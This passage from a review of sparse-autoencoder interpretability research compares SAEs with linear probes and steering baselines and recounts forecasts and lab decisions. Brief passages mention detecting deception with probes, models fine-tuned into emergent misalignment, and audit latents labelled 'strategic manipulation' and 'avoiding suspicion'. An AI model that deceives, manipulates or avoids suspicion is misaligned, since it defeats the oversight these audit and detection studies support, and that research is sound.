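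This favours SAEs, because a high activation of one latent may mean something, while a high value of one raw entry usually does not. Kantamneni and colleagues used a better baseline, which learns which tokens to attend to. SAE probes won 2.2% of the comparisons when they used only the last token. Pooling the latents over the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. When the baseline could also use the whole text, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

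SAEs also seemed good at finding faults in datasets. In CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one latent fired on sentences that were labelled grammatical but looked wrong. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the original labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent did much better than logistic regression.

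That comparison is less impressive than it sounds. On mislabeled sentences, a classifier that copies the original labels is always wrong, while random guessing is right about half the time, so any classifier that follows the original labels less closely has an advantage. On the whole sample, the latent and logistic regression were about equally accurate. Most of the sentences on which logistic regression disagreed with the original labels were ungrammatical, so it could also have revealed the labeling problem.

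The same thing happened with a dataset of human and AI-generated text. A latent that responded to punctuation led the team to discover that AI texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts in a space. The team later found the same difference by running its linear probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it responded most strongly.

SAEs still had a practical advantage here, because descriptions of their latents were already online, and a set of latents can reveal several patterns where one probe direction reveals only the strongest. But Kantamneni and colleagues were looking for something that only SAEs could do, and after improving the baselines they had not found it.

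### Steering

Latents can be used for steering as well as for detecting concepts. Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes so that a chosen concept appears in the text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for both, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE latents, so in principle the SAE had a latent for each one.

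For steering, a language model gave each text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is low if any of the ratings is low. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
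| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of extra weights. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. This method requires no training, and it beat SAEs on both tasks.

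The two SAE rows show that poor descriptions caused most of the failure at detection. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to find the best latent for each concept, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed about 90% of the gap to difference in means. But this only brought SAEs level with a classifier that uses word counts rather than the model's activations, and it did not improve steering.

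SAEs were better at steering than linear probes, which had been among the best methods at detection. A direction that detects a concept well is therefore not always good for producing it. SAEs were only moderately worse than difference in means, but nearly all of these methods were far worse than prompting the model to mention the concept. Prompting is an unusually strong competitor because developers train chat models to follow instructions.

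Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the poor result was at least partly due to the automatic descriptions, which tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed this up using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They looked for latents that fired on posts with a given tag. They dropped rare tags and latents that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, kept at most the 50 best matches, and chose a steering strength for each.

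For several forums, the steering scores were close to what AxBench had reported for LoRA. On the larger Gemma model, LoRA had scored about 0.6 and SAEs less than 0.2, so this is a big improvement for SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random latents, using the latents' published descriptions, and got scores similar to AxBench's SAE scores. This suggests that the improvement came from their choice of latents and labels.

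Their title goes further, claiming that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but prompting still scored higher. The LoRA score came from AxBench's concepts, not the new ones. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on AxBench's, possibly because the labels were simpler, and LoRA might have improved too if the team had rerun it on them. The method also selects the latents that match their labels best, while AxBench sampled from the published list. The result shows that some latents steer well, but not that an SAE will have a good latent for any concept a user has in mind.

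The method also needs labelled data, and SAEs were originally attractive partly because they did not. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents a form of "controlled damage" to the model and see its value mainly in research, where changing a latent can test whether its label is right.

### DeepMind's decision and Marks's objection

Smith and colleagues called their own probing results disheartening but not enough reason to change direction. They had also seen the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, of AxBench, and of a study by Eoin Farrell and co-authors in which SAEs did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. Most of the SAE successes that included comparisons with proper baselines involved simple concepts, such as preventing a model from writing regular expressions,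 a notation for text patterns. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, tasks where they clearly won should not be so hard to find.

The team turned to other work, including comparing models before and after training and studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive. It advised people who kept working on SAEs to spend less time improving reconstruction at a given sparsity and more time understanding specific defects, and cited Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example.

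Marks objected to one step in this reasoning. Nanda had said the team was testing whether SAEs represent concepts crisply and break activations down completely. Marks replied that even a perfect SAE, with nothing missing and every latent understandable, might not produce sparse probes that generalise much better than dense ones. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. He thought this was worth testing, but that a negative answer would count against interpretability in general as much as against SAEs.

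Nanda answered that the probing result was only one of his reasons, and that his own team disagreed about how much weight to give it. But he thought a tool justified on practical grounds should work on a task as important as detecting harmful intent. He would have been "happy with close but worse performance". He took the size of the gap to mean that SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, whatever the reason.

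The evidence on sparse probes favours Marks. Smith and colleagues wrote that they had become much less sure whether even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. Kantamneni and colleagues list a similar doubt among their limitations. A reader of the DeepMind post added that the model's concept might differ slightly from the one the data's labellers had in mind. An SAE that found the model's version would then do worse on the benchmark, even though it had found what an interpretability researcher should want. The reader suggested testing whether latents predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

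But Marks's objection does not apply to the probe on SAE reconstructions. That probe was dense, so it was not limited to a few concepts. It lost accuracy because the SAE had left out information about harmful intent, which is direct evidence that the decomposition was incomplete.

One of the tasks in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, detecting the phrase "living room", also bears on whether latents are crisp. A latent described as responding to mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after the team translated them into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. One could defend it as a precise latent for the English expression, but the description would still have misled anyone who trusted it.

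Marks proposed what he considered a fairer test, in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use. He had done this himself to remove the gender shortcut mentioned earlier. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar, but had a language model rank the latents by their descriptions and mark down those that looked spurious. Dropping the low-ranked latents raised the OOD score by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. These gains were much smaller than the drop from familiar to unfamiliar data, so spurious latents were not the main problem, and the relevant latents also transferred poorly.

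Marks's own results also looked less impressive against stronger baselines. Deleting gendered words from the text worked well on his task, and semantic search did well in an exercise where his team had used SAEs to look for a model's hidden goal. He accepted that the gender task was easier than he had thought, but still believed that interpretability could help where nobody can collect data that separates the unwanted concept from the wanted one.

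### How laboratories use SAEs in 2026

Google DeepMind still develops SAEs, although *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that basic research on such tools remains a lower priority. In December 2025 it released SAEs and related tools for every size of its Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and the team hopes others will find them useful. According to *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), this took about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters in total. The SAEs use a version of Matryoshka training to reduce absorption. Suggested uses include studying jailbreaks and checking whether a model's stated reasoning matches its internal state.

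OpenAI uses SAEs to investigate why models misbehave. A model fine-tuned on bad advice about one narrow topic can become malicious on unrelated topics. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, researchers looked for the latents whose activations rose most after such fine-tuning. They found that several of these related to misaligned personas and helped to cause the bad behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) continued this work in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. Dupre la Tour had also co-written the paper on OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4.

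Anthropic now uses SAEs in its pre-release checks. Its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE features among the interpretability methods the company tried as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the company's methods, describes an SAE trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April. The SAE's latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and researchers estimated which of them had influenced a given action.

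Researchers at all three companies, then, mostly use SAEs to form ideas about a model's behaviour, which fits the earlier distinction between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones. This use is evidence that SAEs are worth having, but weaker evidence that they are better than the alternatives, since an audit that succeeds with an SAE might also have succeeded with a simpler tool. Competing tools have also appeared. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a round-up of papers from mid-2026, presents autoencoders that describe activations directly in ordinary language, and notes that someone still has to interpret an SAE's latents.

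### Which results earlier work implied

Earlier work implied that SAE probes would underperform on familiar data with plenty of labels, and Kantamneni and colleagues predicted this before running their experiment. The shortfall they found was small, and in the DeepMind test it was almost too small to measure.

Earlier work gave less warning that SAEs would be outperformed on unfamiliar data. The image experiments with random lines were only weak evidence of this, and two groups with extensive SAE experience guessed wrong.

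They had also underestimated linear probes, and would not have learned otherwise from the evidence available in 2023. In the discussion that Marks joined, another researcher recalled a project from that year at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, which found that linear probes were excellent classifiers but mostly learned spurious correlations. Anyone who knew this would have expected the probes to do badly on new kinds of jailbreak and would have been more hopeful about SAEs.

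The AxBench result on steering was easier to foresee, although not from sparse coding, which was used to describe data rather than to control the system that produced it. The same MATS project had found that directions from linear probes were useless for steering, while the difference between class averages worked very well. Those results appeared in 2023 as one figure in a paper on representation engineering. Someone at MATS was already working on SAEs that year, but the project left SAEs out of its comparison because they were so new.

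## What critics and practitioners wrote and forecast at the time

Critics had warned about interpretability research for years before the scale-up began, but few were thinking about sparse codes. Most doubted that researchers could tell a correct explanation from a plausible one, or that explanations would be useful in practice. The criticism became more specific as SAEs spread, and in May 2024 one critic made numerical forecasts.

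### Explanations that only look right

In 2016 Zachary Lipton complained in "The Mythos of Model Interpretability" that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant or what the explanations were for. He also warned that an explanation produced after training can be convincing and still mislead. These criticisms apply to almost any method, and he did not name any of the three shortfalls.

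Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for a similar problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a network's decision. The team made maps for a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers and made the maps again. If the maps hardly change, they cannot show what the network learned. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed the test, while plain gradients and GradCAM passed. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures much like the ones from the methods that failed.

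Adebayo and colleagues wrote that the test suits any explanation method, so in principle it applied to SAEs from the start. But the test detects methods that ignore the network, and none of the three shortfalls comes from ignoring it. An SAE could pass the test and still split features, leave out part of the activation and perform worse than a linear probe.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues gave a warning closer to SAEs in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Researchers often interpret a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most, but for one neuron in BERT, those texts had different themes in different datasets. In a set of Quora questions, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

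The team then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of those that most activated a random direction in activation space, and 14% of those drawn at random. Random directions therefore looked as meaningful as neurons, so anyone who judged SAE latents only by their top examples had reason to be careful. SAE latents are easier to check than BERT's neurons, though, because they are usually inactive and researchers can also look at the texts that activate them weakly.

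Bolukbasi and colleagues also described "dataset-level" concepts, which a direction tracks in one collection of texts but not in others. This is the early warning closest to the trouble SAE probes later had with unfamiliar data. But it also applied to linear probes, so no one could have predicted from it that SAE probes would transfer worse.

### Criticism of the field in 2022 and 2023

*Toy Models of Superposition* is the only one of these early sources that discussed dictionary learning on a language model's activations. It listed four difficulties, of which only the unknown number of features comes close to a later shortfall of sparse autoencoders. In the same year, Tilman Räuker, Stephen Casper and two co-authors surveyed more than 300 works on the inner structure of neural networks. They judged much of the research unproductive and asked for more benchmarks. Better benchmarks might have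 exposed the weak practical results of sparse autoencoders sooner, but the survey did not predict those results.

Casper developed the criticism in a series of blog posts in early 2023. He listed four weaknesses of mechanistic interpretability: hand-picked results, toy problems, methods that do not scale, and a failure to accomplish useful tasks. The last is close to the third shortfall, but he was describing the whole field, not sparse coding. In an interview with Daniel Filan that May, he said interpretability was "not actively and reliably producing tools" for finding and fixing faults in models. He thought this was partly to be expected because the field was young.

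Since at least 2012, machine learning researchers had used the word "entanglement" for representations that mix several factors together. In one of the posts, *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, Casper argued that AI safety researchers had taken up much the same problem under the names "polysemanticity" and "superposition" without engaging properly with the older work. He thought the new vocabulary had helped to isolate the two groups from each other. One reader replied that reinventing an idea can be valuable, and another thought some of his claims were too strong.

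The post does not name any of the three shortfalls, but a reader who followed its references would have found ideas close to some of them. Casper cited Francesco Locatello and co-authors on the aims of disentanglement research. In 2019 they had proved that no unsupervised method can be guaranteed to separate the true factors without assumptions about the model and the data. For example, if the factors are independent and normally distributed, rotating them gives a different set of factors but the same data, so the data cannot show which set is right.

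They had also trained more than 12,000 models, in which the random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Better disentanglement did not seem to reduce the number of examples needed for practical tasks. In 2025, SAE researchers similarly reported that dictionaries depended on the seed and that SAE probes did not help when labels were scarce.

The parallel has limits. Locatello and his co-authors studied a different kind of autoencoder, mostly on simple images with a handful of factors. Their proof also doesn't carry over to sparse coding, because a sparse code is usually no longer sparse after a rotation, and that is how the theorems on dictionary learning can single out one answer. The experiments are the better precedent, and they were a reason to check seeds and practical tasks early. (Locatello later co-wrote the 2026 paper with Nelson that tried to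 repair SAEs using the older theory.)

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie came closest to stating the third shortfall before the scale-up. In his August 2023 essay "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability", he wrote that anything one might want to do with interpretability is probably better done without it. The 2025 comparisons found almost exactly this for SAEs. But Segerie was writing about interpretability in general, so his claim doesn't quite qualify as "stated" on the grades used here. He also doubted that anyone could list all of a model's features, which concerns completeness but doesn't describe reconstruction error.

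Segerie, a well-known sceptic, became more hopeful about SAEs shortly before the negative results appeared. When he reviewed the essay around the end of 2024, he kept the first claim and softened the second. He still could not name a mechanistic interpretability technique that beat conventional ones outside toy problems. But he had been "genuinely surprised" that SAEs worked so well, since friends of his had tried the general idea earlier without success. He now thought he might have been wrong about listing features, although he noted that the SAEs left much of Claude 3 Sonnet's activity unexplained.

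### Testing SAEs on random networks

SAE researchers used the randomised-network test early. In their October 2023 paper, Bricken and colleagues gave their one-layer language model random weights and trained an SAE on its activations. Many of the latents fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary pieces of code or LaTeX, and the team could not make sense of them. Automated interpretability scores also differed between the random and trained models, so SAEs passed the test.

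Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on larger models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some of the randomised versions had only random weights, while one kept the trained token vectors and randomised everything else. As a control, they also gave the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, so a repeated word had different numbers each time it appeared.

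They trained SAEs on each version and had a language model describe 100 latents from every SAE. To score a description, the language model judged whether the marked tokens in a set of texts fitted the description. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the control was near chance. On the smallest models the random versions scored lower, which agrees with the 2023 result.

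The reason seems to be that simple latents are easy to score. If a latent fires only on "span", a description of it is easy to write and check, whether or not the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, most latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

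So the SAEs found different things in trained and random networks, but the average score didn't show this. Some people compared the paper to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon. That comparison is a fair criticism of the scores but too harsh a criticism of SAEs. A random network preserves much of the structure in its input, and Heap and colleagues suggest that an SAE may just be recovering that structure.

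Korznikov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the usual scores a year later, by randomising parts of the SAE instead of the language model. Their restricted SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained ones. Like Heap and colleagues, they want researchers to run such baselines routinely. Adebayo and colleagues had made the general case for these baselines in 2018. Their warning helps explain why SAEs' good scores gave so little sign of their failures, though it did not predict what those failures would be.

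### Ten predictions about one paper

By the spring of 2024, people who followed SAEs closely were making much more specific comments about them. Sharkey had described shrinkage, Till had argued that SAEs would learn combinations of common features, and Gurnee had shown that SAE errors hurt a model's predictions more than random noise did. None of them gave a probability for what would happen next.

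On 5 May 2024, sixteen days before *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out, Stephen Casper listed ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might do and gave each a probability. His full wording survives in a question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. The table gives Casper's judgment of each outcome and two scores for each prediction.

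| What the paper might do | Probability | Done? | Casper's measure | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have people judge by eye whether latents look coherent | 99% | Yes | +0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Change the model's behaviour with hand-picked latents | 95% | Yes | +0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 | 0.0400 |
| Fine-tune a model through its SAE and beat methods such as LoRA | 20% | No | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
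| Use an SAE to suppress abilities that its training data did not exercise | 20% | No | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour present in the SAE's training data | 25% | No | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Find and fix a new fault absent from that data | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Detect anomalies without having seen examples | 15% | No | −0.15 | 0.0225 |
| Train the model to withstand disturbances to its latents | 10% | No | −0.10 | 0.0100 |
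| Make arbitrary edits, not ones chosen to suit the SAE | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| **Total** | | **3 of 10** | **−0.74** | **0.2226** |

Casper's measure adds 1 − p for each thing the paper did and subtracts p for each thing it did not do, where p is the probability he gave it. The total equals the number of things the paper did minus the number he expected. His probabilities add up to 3.74 and the paper did three, so the total is −0.74. He concluded that the paper had underperformed.

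The Brier score, a standard measure of a forecaster's accuracy, is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the thing happened, 0 if not). Casper's score is 0.2226/10, or about 0.022. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, so Casper did well.

These results are consistent because Casper's measure is a score for the paper, while the Brier score is a score for his forecasts. If someone had given all ten predictions a probability of 30%, they would have expected three successes, and the paper would have scored 0 on Casper's measure. Errors in opposite directions cancel in that measure but not in the Brier score, so that forecaster's Brier score would be 0.21, nearly ten times worse than Casper's.

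Neither number should carry much weight. If the seven unlikely items were independent, Casper's own probabilities gave a 33% chance that the paper would do none of them, so his forecast did not make that result very surprising. His Brier score also benefited from easy questions. He noted that researchers had already done things like the first three items, while the other seven would have been new or harder. A forecaster who knew only that, and gave each of the first three a 90% chance and each of the rest 10%, would have scored 0.01, which is better than Casper's score.

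Casper thought most of the outcomes were obvious, but he also had to judge whether the paper's work on safety-related latents counted as fixing a harmful behaviour. He decided it did not, because Anthropic had not shown that its method could compete with others. When a reader suggested that the steering examples might count as a practical task, Casper replied that the team had picked edits that suited its latents and had not compared them with any baseline. If he had counted the item as done, his own measure would have risen to +0.26 and the paper would have beaten expectations. The Brier score would have been 0.072, which is still good.

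The ten predictions are weaker forecasts of the three shortfalls than they look. None concerns feature splitting, and reconstruction error appears only as a possible way to detect anomalies. The seven low probabilities concern practical uses, but they are estimates of what Anthropic would publish in one paper. Anthropic could have left out an experiment because nobody had tried it.

Casper's written remarks are more relevant than the numbers they accompany. He doubted that fixing a harmful behaviour with an SAE would compete with screening the training data, and wrote that he would not be surprised if fine-tuning through an SAE did worse than LoRA. On arbitrary edits, he wrote "I don't think it would work well if they tried". (In the same sentence he says he is confident that SAEs *would* compete with other editing methods, but presumably he meant the opposite.) These remarks are about SAEs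 and predate the second cut-off date, so they count as stating part of the third shortfall, covering editing and fine-tuning but not probing.

After the paper appeared, Casper also complained that it left out earlier work on interpretability illusions, including that of Bolukbasi and colleagues, and that its methods seemed prone to these illusions.

Traders on the Manifold question bet on whether anyone would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten items by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It resolved NO. This is weak evidence about SAEs, because only 18 people traded and the threshold was so high that someone who expected SAEs to be very useful could still have bet on NO. The first three items were already done, so researchers had to achieve five of the seven that Casper considered unlikely.

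### What people expected after the scale-up

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), Chris Olah, who led the company's interpretability research, wrote that a year earlier he would have called superposition the most important open problem. He now thought that SAEs had brought very significant progress on it, and he listed five further obstacles: features that SAEs still missed, superposition spread across layers, superposition in attention (the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens), spurious connections caused by interference, and the step from understanding small circuits to understanding the whole model.

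Only the missing features correspond to one of the three shortfalls. Olah pointed out that Anthropic's SAE had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about individual coffee shops and street intersections. He reasoned that if each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model must have at least a hundred times as many features as the 13 million the SAE had found. He called the rare features "dark matter" and thought those below some level of rarity might be effectively impossible to find.

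Engels, Smith and Tegmark later used the same name for reconstruction error, and estimated that features not yet learned made up only a small part of that error in a large SAE. If the same is true for Claude, Olah had identified a real gap, but not the largest source of error.

The same set of updates contains an early sign of the problem with incomplete latents. Nicholas Turner and two colleagues pointed out that Anthropic had found it easier to check whether a concept is present when a latent fires than whether the latent fires whenever the concept is present. They had a language model rate how relevant certain concepts were to 160,000 snippets of text, then checked whether the matching latents had fired. The latents did not fit their labels perfectly. Turner and colleagues found some evidence that several latents together represent a broad topic, but were not sure that this explained all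 the gaps. They published this after the second cut-off date, and Chanin and colleagues gave a fuller account of such gaps later that year.

Olah's list does not mention that SAEs might be less useful than simpler methods, and even Casper expected SAEs to outperform such methods on some task. Neel Nanda had asked on the forecasting site Metaculus whether SAEs or other dictionary learning methods would beat baselines on a practical task within a year. The community's forecast was 63% when Casper wrote about it in October 2024. He called this "surprisingly low" and said he would bet on a higher figure.

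Casper remained critical. In the same post, he sorted interpretability work into five levels of rigour, from mere assertion to a clear benefit for safety, and placed the best recent SAE work on the third, which covers toy or hand-picked demonstrations. But he thought useful engineering was close, partly because he guessed that Nanda's team at Google DeepMind was already working on it.

He also published eight new predictions about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, this time requiring every result to compete with proper baselines. He gave the highest probability, 60%, to researchers finding and fixing a harmful behaviour present in the SAE's training data. Five months earlier he had given a looser version of this prediction 25%. The other seven ranged from 10% to 20%, for a total of 1.65 expected successes across all eight.

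A researcher at Google DeepMind objected that this was too many, because the team would probably write a separate paper about a good result on any one item. The researcher added that the next paper might be about something else, such as basic science or negative results, and recommended predictions with dates, because "the next paper" depends on what a team considers worth publishing. Casper answered that 1.65 did not seem unreasonable. Google DeepMind published negative results the following March.

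SAE users were hopeful at about the same time. In late 2024, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels published the results of a two-week research sprint and claimed in the title that SAE probing was good for "Absolutely something!", a claim they later withdrew.

It is unclear how Metaculus resolved Nanda's question. The negative results of early 2025 do not settle it, because one success would be enough, even if SAEs did worse in most comparisons. Depending on what counts as a practical task, at least two results might qualify: the company Sieve's work on stopping a model from writing regular expressions, and Movva and colleagues' study of news headlines.

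If the question resolved NO, a forecast of 63% would have a squared error of 0.40. Casper's error would be larger, and it would add more to the total error in his forecasting record than all ten of his May predictions combined.

Even so, the 63% forecast is the clearest evidence of what informed people expected just before the main comparisons came out. The forecasters thought success more likely, but still gave a 37% chance that SAEs would not beat the baselines on any practical task within a year. Casper, who had spent two years criticising the field for not being useful, thought the forecast was too pessimistic.

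## Whether this knowledge would have changed the scale-up

A fair test of foresight has to count the warnings that turned out to be wrong. The most prominent warning in 2023, about cost, was at least half wrong. Nobody could tell then which warnings would come true, so a team that acted on the correct ones would probably have acted on some of the wrong ones too.

### The warning about cost

In its December 2022 report, Conjecture estimated that a language model with 256 dimensions might hold more than 100,000 features, or about 400 per dimension. It called the evidence very weak, but wrote that if the ratio held, extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training them. It said this possibility made building models without superposition look "increasingly attractive".

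The estimate was based on the finding that every latent activated at least sometimes, which suggested that even the largest dictionary was too small. But the SAEs were probably undertrained, and Sharkey later explained that he had divided the L1 penalty by the number of latents, so the penalty per latent weakened as the dictionary grew. A weaker penalty lets more latents keep activating, so this mistake may have contributed to the result. He regretted publishing a specific number because many people had read too much into it despite the caveats.

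Anthropic had the same worry. Bricken and colleagues considered a layer of 10,000 neurons and a dictionary 100 times as wide. The encoder and decoder would each need 10 billion weights, and finding rare features might take a large part of the model's training text. They thought the SAE could cost more to train than the model. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues recalled that scaling had been "a major concern" and presented interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet. Aizi, who had published discouraging results from an SAE experiment that March, began his notes on their paper with this success.

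However, the 2022 warning has so far been right about a more ambitious goal, a complete inventory of a model's features. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model, which they called untenable. It would still have been wrong to treat the warning as a reason not to start.

Training models without superposition, the alternative that Conjecture found attractive, did worse. Bricken and colleagues spent a long time trying this and concluded that it would not work. Even when they let only one neuron activate at a time, neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explained this result using a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token.

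- If the neuron fires for one feature only, the model is certain when it fires and has to guess among three tokens when it does not. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron fires for two features, the model always has to choose between two tokens. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Polysemantic neurons give a lower loss than monosemantic ones, so training tends to produce them. On this evidence, a team that had heeded the warning about cost and switched to the alternative would have failed.

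The fear that an SAE could reconstruct its data well and still learn the wrong directions looked like a false alarm after Conjecture's toy experiment. In 2026, however, a harder experiment by Korznikov and colleagues confirmed it.

### Hindsight bias

Knowing that SAEs disappointed people also makes the correct warnings look more obvious than they were. Fischhoff measured this effect in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper. Students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group of 20 did not know how the war had ended. Four other groups of 20 each read a different ending, presented as the true one.

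| Outcome | Estimate without knowing the ending | Estimate after reading that this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four different stories. Reading an outcome raised its estimated probability every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average, which roughly doubled the odds. Asking students to answer as if they did not know the outcome hardly helped, since their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average.

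The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One fact was that the British officers learned caution after early defeats. Students who had read that the British won rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for those who had read that the Gurkhas won and 4.3 for those who had read no ending.

The size of the bias is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to repeat the study, lists one success and two failures. The successful attempt, from 2021, had 890 participants and showed a difference of 0.6 standard deviations.

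The bigger danger in judging SAE research is that hindsight changes which earlier work seems relevant. Someone who knows that SAEs fell short will notice Gregor and LeCun's 2010 paper on fast encoders and Jenatton's tree-structured dictionaries, but may overlook the studies in which sparse word vectors did better than dense ones. A reader in 2023 had access to both sets of work.

### What the teams already knew

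Ignorance of the older literature explains little about the scale-up. Conjecture's team cited sparse coding papers from 1996 to 2003. At Anthropic, many of Bricken's co-authors had tried both traditional dictionary learning and SAEs on toy problems and on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The traditional methods overfitted, and the team chose its weak encoder deliberately. The team also thanked Bruno Olshausen, who co-wrote the 1996 paper on natural images, for detailed comments.

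Researchers who knew about a defect did not always change their methods, either. Templeton and colleagues knew that the L1 penalty caused shrinkage, but they kept it for their largest SAE after trying a tanh penalty and finding the results disappointing.

Bricken and colleagues also knew they had no good way to measure success. They had looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working. One candidate was the total information in the SAE and the data it described, but this did not track how interpretable the latents seemed, and it could favour SAEs with hundreds of active latents over sparser ones. They ended up relying on reading the latents, checking how often they fired, measuring reconstruction error and testing the method on toy models. They described themselves as "wandering in the dark" to some extent. Like Conjecture, Anthropic's researchers had found that the loss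 indicated the right dictionary size on synthetic data but not on real data.

None of the four guides compares an SAE with another method on a practical task. Yet in October 2023, Bricken and colleagues listed what a good decomposition should make possible, including monitoring a network for a specific feature and changing the network's behaviour predictably. They mainly compared their latents with individual neurons, a weak baseline for such tasks. In 2025, SAEs lost to simpler methods on similar tasks.

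Anthropic's public announcement, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, was more confident than the paper. In the announcement, the company wrote that the next primary obstacle was "engineering rather than science". In the paper, the team wondered whether there was a correct number of features at all and listed recognising good features among its greatest challenges. Scaling did need a lot of engineering, as the announcement said, but solving the engineering problem left both of these scientific questions open.

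### Was the bet sound anyway?

A researcher who expected all three shortfalls could still have decided to scale up SAEs. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls interpretability research one of the company's "highest-risk, highest-reward investments". If the reward is large enough, even a modest chance of success justifies the work. There was also no obviously better alternative in 2023. Neurons were polysemantic, training models without superposition had not worked, and traditional dictionary learning methods had overfitted.

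This argument supports some investment, but it does not show how much or justify delaying the tests. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. Marks's view that even poor understanding might be enough supports the same conclusion. If they are right, a comparison on a small model in late 2023 would have been informative, and it would have taken far less compute than training an SAE with millions of latents.

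However, new methods often lose to mature ones at first. The SAEs published in late 2023 were for small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that training on more data made the latents clearer. If an SAE had lost on a small model, researchers could therefore easily have concluded that the SAE or the model needed to be bigger.

An early test could also have given the wrong answer. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues compared some of their latents with a simple baseline, a difference in means computed from the few positive and negative examples they had used to find each latent. They could not interpret the resulting directions, most of which failed to steer the model even where the latents succeeded. They warned that the result applied only when examples were scarce and that the practical advantage of the latents remained to be seen. In the AxBench comparison a year later, difference-in-means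 directions beat SAEs at both detection and steering.

### The Othello test

Researchers ran one inexpensive test during the scale-up. It used Othello-GPT, a small language model that learns to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Earlier work had shown that linear probes can tell from the model's activations whether each square is empty, holds a disc of the player whose turn it is, or holds an opponent's disc. Researchers therefore have a list of features they know are present in Othello-GPT, which they lack for ordinary language models.

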